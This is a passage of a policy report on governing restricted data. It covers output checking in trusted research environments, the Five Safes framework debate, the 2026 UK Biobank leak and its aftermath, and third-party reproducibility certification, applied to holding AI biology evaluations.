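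The service handled 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and the monthly number rose from under 10 to more than 40. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives these further details:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Files in a request | Median of 5; three-quarters of requests had fewer than 13 |
| Requests per project | Median of 2, across 84 projects |
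| First response | 49% within two days, 91% within seven |
| Time spent on a review | About 55% took under 10 minutes and about 95% under 30 (75 requests, August to October 2022) |

The response time covers only the wait for the checkers' first reply, so a researcher who had to correct a table waited longer for its release. The short reviews are plausible for a platform where nobody can ordinarily export a patient's record and most files contain summary results. They also fit Alves and Ritchie's rough division of requests, in which 90 per cent are routine and need no expertise, 9 per cent need some judgement, and 1 per cent are novel and need a new rule. Text from biology evaluations would probably count as novel for some time.

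These figures measure speed and workload. They do not include how often checkers refused a file or how often the two disagreed, although the service records each checker's mark for every file and could presumably count both. Refusal and agreement rates for other services were not found either. Green and colleagues drew on a 2024 retreat attended by 20 people from 15 organisations, where the number of outputs that one checker missed and another caught was listed only as something services might measure. They recommend that the second person check only what the first has passed, which saves time, but they admit that the second may then trust the first too much. OpenSAFELY's independent reviews avoid that problem but take more work.

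Researchers could test output checking directly by planting unsafe outputs among ordinary ones and counting how many the checkers catch, or by giving several checkers the same files and comparing their decisions. We found no published test of either kind.

The nearest thing is a set of reconstructed near misses at PIONEER, a health data enclave in Birmingham. Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, used invented patients to recreate three cases in which staff had stopped real records from leaving:

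- A researcher asked to export a model's performance figures. The file format had saved other objects from the computer's memory along with them, including the patient data used for training.
- A type of model called a support vector machine had kept some of its training records as part of its own structure. The researcher had rescaled the values, but the averages in the same export request would have let a reader reverse the scaling.
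- A report in web-page format contained whole spreadsheets, encoded as what looked like random letters and numbers.

The software gave no warning in any of the cases, and file size was not a reliable clue. Staff found the records by opening the files and looking through them, which took specialist knowledge. Baragilly and colleagues also hid invented patient records in a notebook file, where they were invisible in the program people normally use to read it, but did not ask checkers to find them. The cases show that careful staff can catch well-hidden data, but not how much they miss, because a near miss is known only if somebody notices it.

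Most output checking is still manual. Only two of the 22 operators whom Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed used automated tools on exports, and none thought that software could replace people yet. They also described manual checks as slow and error-prone. Jefferson and Smith (2026) report in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* that the vast majority of the UK's secure data environments still rely on manual checking. They give no percentage, but estimate that there are around 100 such environments. Their source is a survey by DARE UK, the research programme that Jefferson directs, and it was unpublished when they wrote in May 2026. They also mention that UK Biobank had not yet put full output checking in place.

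Manual review also limits how much time researchers can save with faster computing. In tests described in *Five safes task execution service*, a system for sending analyses to several enclaves returned simple results from invented patient records in 21 to 51 seconds, but manual review before release remained the main cause of delay.

Checkers also differ in how independent they are. NHS England has a separate team that checks outputs. In a Greater Manchester environment described in *The challenges of replication*, a second analyst was supposed to check every export, but no technical control enforced this. On the research platform in *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, a project's own chief investigator usually appoints the person who approves the project's outputs. Some data owners ask to see results before release, and Green and colleagues advise services to establish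 whether the owner may refuse release and on what grounds. An AI developer with that right could block a finding that was embarrassing but not hazardous.

### Sentences instead of numbers

Enclaves do release text, and the Secure Research Service accepts descriptive text and full papers as outputs, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Checkers can apply the ordinary rules to much of this text because it reports statistics in words. If an author writes that a sample included only seven women of a certain age, the checker can treat that number like a count in a table.

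Green and colleagues recommend clearing only the statistics for release and letting researchers write their papers outside the enclave. A full paper may contain a revealing remark about a person. Checkers would have to read all the text to catch it, and they would need enough staff to do so accurately. Tools such as SACRO check only the statistics. People can also hide information in text files. Operators interviewed by Kavianpour and colleagues mentioned white text on a white background and deleted passages that a reader could restore with undo.

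Green and colleagues found relatively few guidelines on assessing qualitative outputs, such as quotations from interviews, and knew of no obvious best practice. They advise any service that wants to offer qualitative data to give its staff special training and to expect to write and evaluate its own rules. No evidence has been found on how often checkers miss a sensitive sentence or how long they take to check a page of prose.

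The existing methods would work for part of an AI biology evaluation. A checker could treat average scores from an uplift trial like any other table about people, applying a threshold to each group and comparing the table with earlier releases. A threshold wouldn't work for a quotation from a transcript, because it protects a record by combining it with others, and a quotation can't be combined with anything. An output may also be dangerous without identifying anyone. Before clearing a reviewer's note that an answer key gives the wrong temperature for one step, for example, a checker would have to know what the correct temperature would allow a reader to do. Output checkers aren't trained to screen for hazardous biology of that kind.

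## Arguments for and against the Five Safes as a framework

A custodian could describe its plans for holding biology evaluations under all five headings of the Five Safes (projects, people, settings, data and outputs) before hiring anyone able to check a transcript. Critics think this is a flaw in the framework. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) attacked it in *Not fit for Purpose*, while the Australian government was consulting on a federal data-sharing law based on it. Green and Ritchie defended it three years later. They answer that critique by name only on the meaning of "safe", so their position on its other points has to be taken from their replies to other critics. Ritchie devised the framework, so he is defending his own work. The dispute is entirely conceptual, as neither paper compares leaks at organisations that use the framework with leaks at those that do not.

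### Four objections and the replies

Culnane and colleagues object that Australian privacy law already has tests for disclosing personal information, and that the Five Safes adds a second set of vague ones. They argue that people's privacy rights shrink if officials use the Five Safes tests instead of the legal ones. Under the law, an agency may disclose personal information with consent, for example, or for a purpose related to the one it was collected for. The law no longer covers information once nobody in it is "reasonably identifiable". South Australia had put the Five Safes into statute although it had no privacy law for its public sector.

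Green and Ritchie reject another proposal, for a sixth dimension called "safe law", because they think that asking whether a project is appropriate already includes asking whether it is lawful. They add that modern data protection laws also avoid absolute standards and weigh several controls together. This is a fair answer where a privacy statute exists and somebody applies it, but it doesn't help in South Australia. It also wouldn't help an AI developer holding transcripts, because privacy law protects identifiable people and wouldn't cover a hazardous protocol that doesn't identify anyone.

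The second objection is that the framework gives no preference to strong technical protections. Culnane and colleagues favour differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise to statistics so the results reveal very little about whether any one person is in the data. They contrast it with k-anonymity, an older method that makes each record match several others on details such as age and postcode. Attackers have defeated k-anonymity, but a custodian could use either method and declare its data safe.

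Green and Ritchie concede that the framework does not rank such measures, but defend the omission. Software can calculate the risk of identification to many decimal places, but the answer depends on what the analyst assumes about an attacker's motives, time and other sources of information, and nobody can calculate the chance that an authorised user will sell market-sensitive figures. Ritchie and Green wrote more bluntly in *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* (2020) that the guarantee of differential privacy holds only in very constrained circumstances and that most statistical agencies had largely rejected the method. Bailie and Gong value the mathematical rigour of differential privacy but point out that it covers only parts of the framework's data and outputs dimensions.

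These are good reasons not to give an enclave a single risk score, but weaker reasons for treating all measures alike. Even without a score, a custodian can tell that blocking downloads on a terminal protects files better than a signed promise not to download them.

Third, Culnane and colleagues argue that the framework treats risk as fixed at the moment of approval. A trustworthy researcher's motives may change, and one project's data may feed into another. People who can't be identified from a file today may become identifiable once someone publishes a second file that can be matched with it. They compare the framework with cryptography, where specialists rate a key as adequate against a given level of attacker until a given date.

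Green and Ritchie discuss time in response to the Australian Computer Society's proposal for a "safe lifecycle" dimension. They teach data managers to treat collection, processing and analysis as separate problems, and accept that a lifecycle might help to connect them, though not as a dimension of its own. So a custodian can reassess its risks within the framework, but the framework doesn't require it to. The objection applies to the framework but not to every enclave that uses it, since ONS makes researchers renew their accreditation every five years. The need to reassess could be greater for biology evaluations, because a transcript that lacks one step of a protocol becomes more dangerous when somebody publishes that step elsewhere.

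The last objection is to the word "safe". A custodian can make its users perfectly safe only by admitting nobody, and its data perfectly safe only by deleting them. Any lower level of safety falls on a scale that nobody has defined, and Culnane and colleagues think "safe" reassures people more than "low risk" would. Green and Ritchie call this a straw man, because the framework treats each dimension as a scale and never required perfection. That doesn't answer the complaint that the scale is undefined, and they agree with their critics that there is no meaningful measure for any of the five dimensions. They consider this a strength, because decision-makers then have to collect evidence and reach agreement instead of relying on a dubious number.

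They also accept that a custodian can use the framework badly. They imagine a plan that skips ethical review, gives the data to people who promise to look after it, and leaves the detail in because staff did not recognise anyone. Such a plan would still use the Five Safes. They call one British government organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. In their view, the framework is "an empty structure, by design", which helps people organise their decisions but does not certify that any decision was right.

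### Whether one control can make up for another

Supporters often compare the framework to a graphic equaliser, on which a sound engineer raises one frequency and lowers another. Culnane and colleagues compare it to a house of cards. In their example, a secure remote system does not make up for weak vetting of users, because a dishonest user can still photograph the screen, or record it and extract the data with software.

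Suppose a computer system and an exit check would each, on its own, stop nine in ten attempts to remove records. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But if the same trick defeats both, such as hiding records inside an ordinary-looking file, as many as one in ten may succeed.

Green and Ritchie agree that the dimensions depend on one another. The computer system may affect whether a user makes a mistake, and the user's training may affect whether the system's controls work. The disagreement is over how often a strong control can make up for a weak one. The house of cards comparison seems too pessimistic for some designs. OpenSAFELY, for example, does not show researchers patient records, so even a dishonest researcher cannot copy them from her screen.

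### Purpose first, and how narrowly to define it

If the five dimensions depend on one another, a custodian needs somewhere to start. In 2020 Ritchie and Tava argued in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?* that it should start with the purpose of the project. They had often asked people on their courses to rank the five, and participants had made good cases for each. The Australian consultation challenged Ritchie and Tava's thinking because most concerns were about purpose. People asked who decides what is in the public interest, and how to stop data approved for one use from being passed on for another.

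On this view, the custodian first settles the scope, users and duration of a project, and drops it if the likely benefits do not outweigh the costs and reasonable risks. The controls on people, settings and outputs put that decision into practice. The custodian chooses the level of detail in the data last, once everyone knows the circumstances in which researchers will use the data.

Ritchie and Tava admit that many of the costs and benefits can't be measured. Culnane and colleagues point out that applicants describe their own projects, so a dishonest one can write a respectable description. By 2023 Green and Ritchie were treating the order of the Five Safes as a suggestion, since the detail in the data is sometimes fixed and the other controls have to adjust to it. This would often be true of biology transcripts, because a reviewer can't tell whether the model got the hazardous step right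 if the custodian has deleted it. Starting with purpose would still help the custodian decide who has to read what, because someone who is only checking the arithmetic behind a score doesn't need the transcripts.

The Office for Statistics Regulation has questioned how narrowly a project's purpose should be defined. In July 2023 it recommended that the UK Statistics Authority review the framework, given twenty years of new technology and more complex links between datasets. Ed Humpherson, its Director General for Regulation, later tentatively suggested replacing "safe projects" with "safe programmes". His example is a researcher studying the link between wealth and health who can't know in advance which variables will matter. Under project approval she has to name them and may have to apply again if she chose badly, while programme approval would cover the whole area.

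Humpherson published the idea along with the cautions he received, including that what one group calls a programme another may call a project, so changing the word might achieve little. Data owners could instead publish the uses they will never approve, or provide better descriptions and synthetic copies of their data for researchers to explore before they apply. Ritchie favoured looser approvals, pointing out that researchers who fear the delay of an amendment have a strong incentive to request as much data as possible at the start. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good* reports that, by July 2024, the UK Statistics Authority and the Research Accreditation Panel had committed to engaging with the recommended review.

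Broader approval would suit a reviewer of AI evaluations, who can't know beforehand which transcripts contain a grading error. But it would also let her read more of the hazardous text and make it harder to notice if her work drifted from its original purpose.

### Two enclaves with the same five headings

Two health data enclaves could both fill in all five headings of the Five Safes even if only one of them checked what researchers took out. Suppose both approve projects, train researchers, remove names and keep their records on a secure server. Staff at the first inspect every file before it leaves, while researchers at the second sign a contract promising to take out only summary results and then download the files themselves. The second enclave can still write under "outputs" that its researchers may release only results that identify nobody.

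Suppose a researcher tries to export a file of patient records, either by accident or to sell it. Staff at the first enclave have a chance to stop her, but nobody at the second does. This example is close to real practice. Jefferson and Smith explain that UK Biobank relied more on contracts than on technical controls before somebody offered its data for sale online.

A defender could say that the framework worked, because the second custodian had to write something about outputs and any careful reader would see the gap. That is true if an outsider reads the answer and can insist on a better one. A critic could reply that the contract is a control on people, which the custodian has counted twice. No rule in the framework would fail the second enclave, because the framework permits a weak control in one dimension if the others make up for it.

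Green and Ritchie describe work by other researchers on "red lines", which are minimum requirements that no other control can replace. For example, a custodian would have to fully anonymise any data it releases without restrictions. An exit check could be a red line wherever researchers can read individual records, but the custodian or someone with authority over it would have to add that rule to the framework.

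### Accreditation and the SATRE specification

Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation for Britain's secure health data environments. They write that without mandatory standards, each institution decides which basic protections to have, and similar data may be treated very differently in different places. Scotland already accredits its health data environments, known as Safe Havens, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits environments for non-health data under the Digital Economy Act.

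They suggest SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, as the benchmark. Its project report, *SATRE*, lists 160 statements about how to run an enclave, and an enclave must meet the 75 mandatory ones to comply. For example, SATRE requires operators to audit their organisation against relevant standards, but only recommends that they measure the performance of their information governance. According to DARE UK's *Standardised Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE)*, version 2.0 also covers controlling outputs from AI and machine learning.

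The list of mandatory requirements partly answers the complaint that "safe" has no standard behind it, because an enclave can't make up for a missing item by being strong elsewhere. However, the list's developers drew on a survey of 105 people from about 60 organisations, along with meetings and public sessions. The requirements therefore reflect what people in the field consider good practice, not evidence about which controls prevent leaks.

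The choice of assessor also matters. *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* (Sood, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SATRE as a common baseline for enclaves to evaluate themselves against, and Bailie and Gong note that the Five Safes is also a self-assessment. The second enclave in the example might mark its own contract as sufficient under either scheme, whereas an outside inspector could ask to see the exit check. Jefferson has some stake in the proposal because her programme developed SATRE, but the case for outside inspection does not depend on which checklist the inspector uses.

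Defenders of the Five Safes also support accreditation. Ritchie and Green compare it to a driving licence, which an authority grants after a test and can take away for dangerous driving. They warn that a system based on broad principles can be unclear at first and may raise concerns about uneven treatment. Accreditation is also limited because an inspector can confirm that an enclave has an exit check without learning how much the check misses, unless she tests it with planted files.

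### What the custodian still has to decide

The Five Safes would give a custodian of biology evaluations a list of decisions to make, a warning that each affects the others, and a vocabulary that statistical agencies and health services already understand. The custodian would need other sources for its legal powers, its minimum controls, a timetable for reviewing those controls, and someone independent to inspect them.

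The custodian would also have to decide how much risk to accept. Bailie and Gong observe that people who use the framework accept weaker controls for projects of great public interest, although public interest does not reduce the risk. They regard this as a judgement about what is appropriate, and suggest that agencies use surveys and interviews to find out what the public would accept. That could work for patient records, because most people can imagine how a leak would affect them. For a laboratory protocol, the custodian would first need biosecurity specialists to estimate the harm a leak could do.

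The framework also assumes that the custodian can be trusted. Statistical offices usually have a public mandate and no commercial interest in what researchers find, but an AI developer could have strong controls under all five headings and still want to block an embarrassing result.

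## What incident records show

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese consumer website offered health data on as many as 500,000 British volunteers. The data came from UK Biobank, a charity that gives researchers around the world access to the volunteers' genetic data, test results and linked health records. UK Biobank described its controls using the Five Safes, but it did not check the files that researchers took out.

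The fullest account is the report of an Oversight Committee that UK Biobank (2026) set up after the incident. The committee was not independent of the charity. UK Biobank describes three members as its trustees and two as external members of its Information Governance Committee. The charity's general counsel was both the committee's secretary and one of the executives it interviewed. An outside risk expert added a commentary.

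### How the data left the platform

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded de-identified UK Biobank data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not share them, and delete them when the project ended. In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service, to all researchers, because whole genomes were too large to send out. Researchers could still download other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank moved almost all new work to the platform and marked its data files as non-downloadable.

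That block covered only the files UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers still needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had created. Someone could open a protected file, alter it or copy part of it into a new one, and download the new file as if it were a result. The rules and compulsory training forbade this, but no person or program checked the contents of the files. UK Biobank's committee believes the people behind all three listings altered the data and then exported it.

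UK Biobank already knew that its platform had no output check. It had identified the loss or publication of data as its highest strategic risk, and in 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep general practitioners' records off the platform until the platform had an output check. It estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was buying an automated system instead. In March 2026, the month before the incident, *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the health privacy campaign group medConfidential, described the platform as "seemingly without output checking". The group added that nobody had independently assessed the platform against the Five Safes.

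UK Biobank listed its review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs". That review might catch a careless table, but it happens after the files have left, and someone who copies records to sell them need not publish anything. In this respect UK Biobank resembled the second enclave in the earlier example.

Checking files would be easier for AI evaluations than for UK Biobank, which had to notify 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform. A few dozen reviewers of biology evaluations would probably produce few enough files for staff to read them all.

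### Three listings and an anonymous email

On 14 April a researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Alibaba group. The researcher, presumably in China, asked to remain anonymous. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer the records of individual participants.

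The sellers' samples included participants' pseudonyms. Staff compared them with UK Biobank's internal records and could work out which project had received the data, in one case from a single screenshot.

| Listing | What the seller offered | Where the trail led | Explanation from the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A project at the Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported the data and listed them |
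| 2 | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of pseudonyms | The screenshot led to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but a dataset from the seller led to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | Nobody has explained how the screenshot came to be in the listing |
| 3 | Tables with some health outcomes | A project at Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered got in through a registered researcher's account and exported the data |

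A second anonymous informant wrote on 25 April about MUMDATA, a Chinese data analysis and training company. UK Biobank couldn't link the informant's sample to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University.

In the first and third cases, UK Biobank had vetted and trained the account holders, but other people used the accounts. According to UK Biobank's *Enable Two-Factor Authentication on UKB-RAP by Monday 23rd June* (2025), researchers have needed a code from an app as well as a password since June 2025. The committee does not date the exports, so they may have happened before that. The code would also do little to stop an account holder who is willing to share access, because they can read it out to a colleague. France's CASD requires a fingerprint and smart card, which would be harder to lend because the account holder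 has to be present.

UK Biobank already employed a contractor to search the internet and the dark web, but none of its monitoring for exposed data had picked up the listings. The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. The risk expert thought that without the tip-off UK Biobank might never have learned of the sale.

Tracing a leak through pseudonyms could also work for evaluation transcripts if the custodian gave each reviewer a slightly different copy. It would identify the source of a file copied whole, but not the source of a laboratory step that a reviewer had described in her own words. In either case, somebody would first have to find the leak.

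### What the committee could not verify

UK Biobank's committee relied heavily on what the institutions and their lead researchers told it, and had little opportunity to check it. The committee did not know who the sellers were, what their motives were or who stood to benefit. UK Biobank had obtained the platform's activity logs going back to mid-2024, but it was still reviewing them in June and warned that they might be incomplete. Only the project itself has confirmed that the data at the Second Xiangya Hospital were deleted.

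The size of the leak is also uncertain. Ian Murray, the minister who announced the incident, told Parliament that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). The committee's evidence for the listing that claimed this is the seller's description and screenshots of part of the data.

Murray and the committee both believe that nobody bought the data. Murray cited "the vendor", apparently Alibaba, as the source. Sellers were able to supply data, since the lead researcher in Beijing and UK Biobank's contractor each obtained a participant-level dataset while investigating. Xianyu does not transfer data, so sellers have to deliver it by other routes, such as a cloud drive. The belief that there were no sales may well be right, but it depends on marketplace records, and a buyer could have made a private arrangement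 that left no trace there.

The claim about re-identification has a similar weakness, because it counts only cases that UK Biobank heard about. UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their active cooperation, which the committee presents as a rate of less than one in 500,000 over 14 years. Somebody who recognised a neighbour in the data would have no reason to report it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute points to a Guardian demonstration in which two data points were enough to identify a participant in leaked data. The committee notes that the participant had cooperated, but a relative or colleague may know the same sort of facts without any cooperation.

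### Copies that were already outside

Researchers had been accidentally publishing UK Biobank data before anyone tried to sell the data. Journals commonly ask authors to post their analysis code on a public site such as GitHub, and some authors uploaded participant data with it. Other people can copy the data before anyone notices.

It is unclear how often this happened. Digital Health News' *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* reports that in March 2026 UK Biobank confirmed it had happened dozens of times. Rocher says the data leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year. The two figures may be counts of different things, since one careless researcher can publish many files. The campaign group medConfidential claims in *consolidated biobank questions* (2026) that UK Biobank had no effective way to contact the researchers responsible and resorted to sending hosting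 sites many legal takedown requests. The committee says only that UK Biobank actively pursues the problem.

These accidents arose from twelve years of downloads. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024. About 700 whose agreements have ended have not confirmed that they deleted the data. In April 2026, around 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running, all due to end by April 2027. An airlock on the platform has no effect on these copies. A confirmation of deletion does not prove that the data were deleted, so the committee wants UK Biobank to audit a sample of institutions chosen by risk, as the agreement allows.

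The committee expects accidental publication to stop once researchers no longer hold data on their own machines. That seems right for most future cases, but it doesn't address copies already shared. An AI developer planning an enclave would have the same problem if it had already sent transcripts to contractors or outside testers. It would have to find out who held copies before it could say what the enclave protected.

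### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, cutting off analyses in mid-run. It told researchers to expect access again in early May. The committee's report, dated 1 June, made nine recommendations, all of which the board accepted:

1. Tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours. This time the full board had heard after a week.
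2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day. Many had learned of the incident from the news.
3. Commission an external security review.
4. Review the whole process for granting access, including tougher sanctions.
5. Set up a security team to look for misuse and exposed data.
6. Remove the data that researchers have already downloaded, and audit the results.
7. Install an airlock, with people checking files at first and software later.
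8. Commission outside research on the risk of re-identification, including through new AI models.
9. Review how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The near misses at PIONEER show that such an incident is still possible with an output check in place, so the committee overstates when it writes that one "should no longer be possible". Still, an airlock would have given somebody a chance to notice a table of participants, and nobody had that chance in any of the three cases.

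Reopening took far longer than UK Biobank had first expected. *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice from the chief executive, announced a phased return from September. Researchers could not download results at first. Staff would start checking outputs by hand later in the year, with limited capacity, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The committee's report gives a slower timetable, with the software that judges the files due between April and June 2027.

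UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says that before the platform reopens, outside experts must confirm that it is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied with it. Researchers and their institutions must also have completed their training, annual reports and data deletion. As announced, all data leaving the platform will have to pass through the airlock, and similar controls will apply to uploads from untrusted sources.

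In mid-September, researchers were still asking when the platform would reopen. Around the start of November, SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reported that the outside experts had approved the platform but that more than 20,000 researchers were still waiting for the data suppliers' decision. UK Biobank had barred some people because they had not removed participant data from private code repositories. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), published on 13 November, described the phased opening as still to come, with fuller vetting of researchers and institutions. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited users to a session on the "staged reopening" on 16 December but did not say who had regained access.

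The closure had therefore lasted at least six months, and much of the disruption fell on honest researchers. UK Biobank extended every project by six months. Louise Thomas, an imaging researcher at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that work had stopped for doctoral students and postdocs. She also objected to moving all imaging research to the platform, because some models take months to develop and need direct access to the images.

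In July the Department of Health and Social Care published guidance on genomic data, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance focuses on the Five Safes, which UK Biobank was already using when the data got out.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and theft

The word "breach" covers behaviour that needs different remedies. A researcher who uploads a folder of code without noticing the data inside it has made an honest mistake. Training may prevent that, and software can scan the folder for data. Leniency towards people who report themselves, as at the US Census Bureau, also helps, because people who expect harsh punishment will hide their errors.

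Other people break a rule because it is inconvenient. They lend a login to a colleague whose registration is taking too long, or keep a dataset after the contract has ended in case a journal asks for revisions. They mean no harm, but they remove a protection the custodian relies on. Quicker registration would reduce the temptation to share logins, and regular audits would find some of the violations that still occur.

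Training doesn't stop a person who takes data to sell them. The custodian needs a technical barrier, and the law has to be enforceable against the thief. UK Biobank banned four hospitals. The criminal investigations section of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, asked about a possible offence by a third party under the Data Protection Act 2018, but it isn't clear what a British regulator could do about a seller in China.

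A single incident can involve more than one of these. The account holders in the first and third cases may have lent their logins as a favour, in which case a shortcut made the theft possible, or they may not have known that anyone else was using their accounts. The institutions' explanations, as UK Biobank's committee relays them, do not make clear which happened.

Banning a whole institution gives it a reason to supervise its staff, but also a reason not to report what it finds. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital before the investigation ended, although the hospital's lead researcher had helped to obtain the dataset, which turned out to come from another project. The ban may be reconsidered. Both informants chose to remain anonymous, so a custodian of biology evaluations should probably let reviewers report colleagues anonymously.

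### What a low count of breaches can mean

The UK Biobank case is not enough to estimate a breach rate for enclaves in general. It involved one custodian with an unusually large number of users and no exit check, so it is a poor guide to the Secure Research Service or the American data centres. The Census Bureau's rules on penalties also do not show how often anyone has incurred them.

A register of breaches is more informative if it separates mistakes, shortcuts and theft, gives the number of active users, and records who noticed each breach first. The last item matters because the number of recorded breaches depends on both how many happened and what share somebody noticed. An enclave that has 40 breaches a year and detects a tenth of them will report 4, the same number as an enclave that has 5 and detects four-fifths.

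A high share of breaches that are self-reported is similarly ambiguous. It may mean that researchers are honest and trust the custodian to treat them fairly, or that the custodian's own monitoring detects few breaches.

Two ways of finding breaches can give a rough idea of how many both have missed. If an enclave's monitoring finds 10 leaks, outsiders report 10, and 5 appear on both lists, then the monitoring caught half of the leaks that outsiders knew about. If it also caught half of the others, there were about 20 leaks in total, 5 of which nobody found. This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. Leaks that are hard to find are often hard for everyone, so the true number is likely to be higher. At UK Biobank, monitoring had found none of the listings before the email arrived, so there was no overlap to base an estimate on.

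A custodian can also test its monitoring by posting a harmless, specially marked file on a site where stolen data might appear and timing how long its staff or contractor take to find it. An AI developer could do this with a fake transcript. The test would cover only copied files, not what reviewers remember.

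## Rerunning restricted-data studies before publication

Output checkers decide whether an enclave's results are safe to publish, not whether they are correct. Readers can't check correctness either, because they can't see the data. But someone with access can run the author's code on the same data, and the results are reproducible if this produces the paper's numbers again. This test is narrower than a reanalysis, in which the second researcher makes her own analytical choices.

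Journals usually make reruns possible by asking authors to publish their data and code, but an author who used restricted data can publish only the code. Peer reviewers could apply for access to the data, but at CASD, the French secure data centre, they would have needed the same approval and enrolment as any researcher, which could take months. Gadouche writes in *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)*, the English version of his 2019 article, that in practice no reviewer had the time or resources to do this.

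In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19. *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* recounts that independent reviewers later tried to replicate the analysis, but the company Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset to them. The authors asked for a retraction, which came two weeks after publication. If a reviewer had asked for the data before publication, Surgisphere might still have refused, but the journal would have known about the refusal before it published the results.

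### How cascad certifies a paper

Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded cascad, a non-profit certification agency, in 2019. French universities and research bodies fund it, and its staff are mostly engineers and graduate students. In April of that year it began a pilot with CASD to certify papers based on the centre's confidential data. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* and Gadouche's article, a request goes through these steps:

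1. The author sends cascad the paper, the code and a README, a file of instructions that lists the datasets, the software and the version of every add-on. She comments the code and either uses the same variable names as in the paper or supplies a glossary.
2. A cascad reviewer takes the case. The statistical secrecy committee has accredited this person to work with the data, so the journal does not need to apply.
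3. CASD opens a temporary virtual machine containing the code and a copy of the raw data that the author used. The reviewer has access only while the certification lasts.
4. The reviewer runs the code and compares the results with every table and figure in the paper.
5. cascad sends the author a certificate and normally puts the paper and code in Zenodo, an open repository. CASD closes the virtual machine. During the pilot it kept an encrypted archive of the programs and data for five years.

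CASD uses a separate environment for security, but the separation also makes the test stricter. If an author corrected a few records by hand and forgot about it, her code would still run in her own workspace, where the corrected file is saved, but it would fail in a separate environment that held only the raw data.

Pérignon (2024), in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, describes the comparison in more detail. The reviewer compares every number in the tables, and the level, shape and position of the curves and points in the figures. Apart from getting access to restricted data, the hardest and slowest task is usually recreating the author's computing environment. A surprisingly large share of code also does not produce finished tables, so the reviewer has to search for each number in a long log file.

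When cascad works for a journal, it reports any discrepancies to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper has passed. Pérignon thinks the editor's role is important because an outside verifier may not know the field's standards. He also recommends checking certified papers again before publication, since authors often change their analysis during peer review. A developer that revised a model report after certification would likewise need another rerun.

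### Time, cost and volume

A certification takes 15 to 30 days, and cascad charges €500 for each one. CASD pays for the secure environment for a project's first certification request and charges €2,000 for each later one, so a second certificate costs €2,500 in all. This is cheap compared with most research projects, and probably trivial for an AI company.

By late March 2025, CASD had counted more than 30 certifications since the pilot, or about five a year. Pérignon cites a search that found 134 articles based on CASD data, published in 91 journals. If each certification had gone to a different one of those articles, about a quarter of the articles would be certified. He uses the figures to argue for a single verifier, since otherwise each of the 91 journals would have to seek accreditation separately. The same reasoning could apply to AI evaluations if several developers accepted one vetted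 reviewer.

CASD's count does not show how many papers failed at first, or what the reviewers found wrong. A pass rate would also be hard to interpret, because authors volunteer for certification and those with untidy code are less likely to ask. cascad's work for journals is larger, with around 80 verifications by 2024 for the American Economic Association and Britain's Royal Economic Society, though many of those papers used data the authors could share.

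### The American rule for outside replicators

The American Economic Association (AEA) publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other leading journals. In 2018 it appointed Lars Vilhuber as its first Data Editor, to check the data and code behind its papers. Undergraduates with about 20 hours of training do almost all the reruns in his laboratory at Cornell University, according to the AEA Data Editor.

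If the laboratory can't get access to the data, it may ask somebody who already has it. The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* sets conditions for this third-party replicator, who must:

- have no affiliation with the association's editorial offices and no involvement in the research project;
- disclose any conflicts of interest;
- download the code from the place the Data Editor names, and take no code or instructions directly from the author;
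- have no direct contact with the author, except where necessary to get access to the data;
- send the report to the Data Editor, and mention in it any help or clarification that the author gave.

The replicator can't ask the author for help, so the rerun tests the written instructions as well as the code. If she called the author whenever a program stopped, she might get all the right numbers, but the next person to try would have the same problems. The replicator also has to consider whether someone unfamiliar with the data could find and obtain them using only the README.

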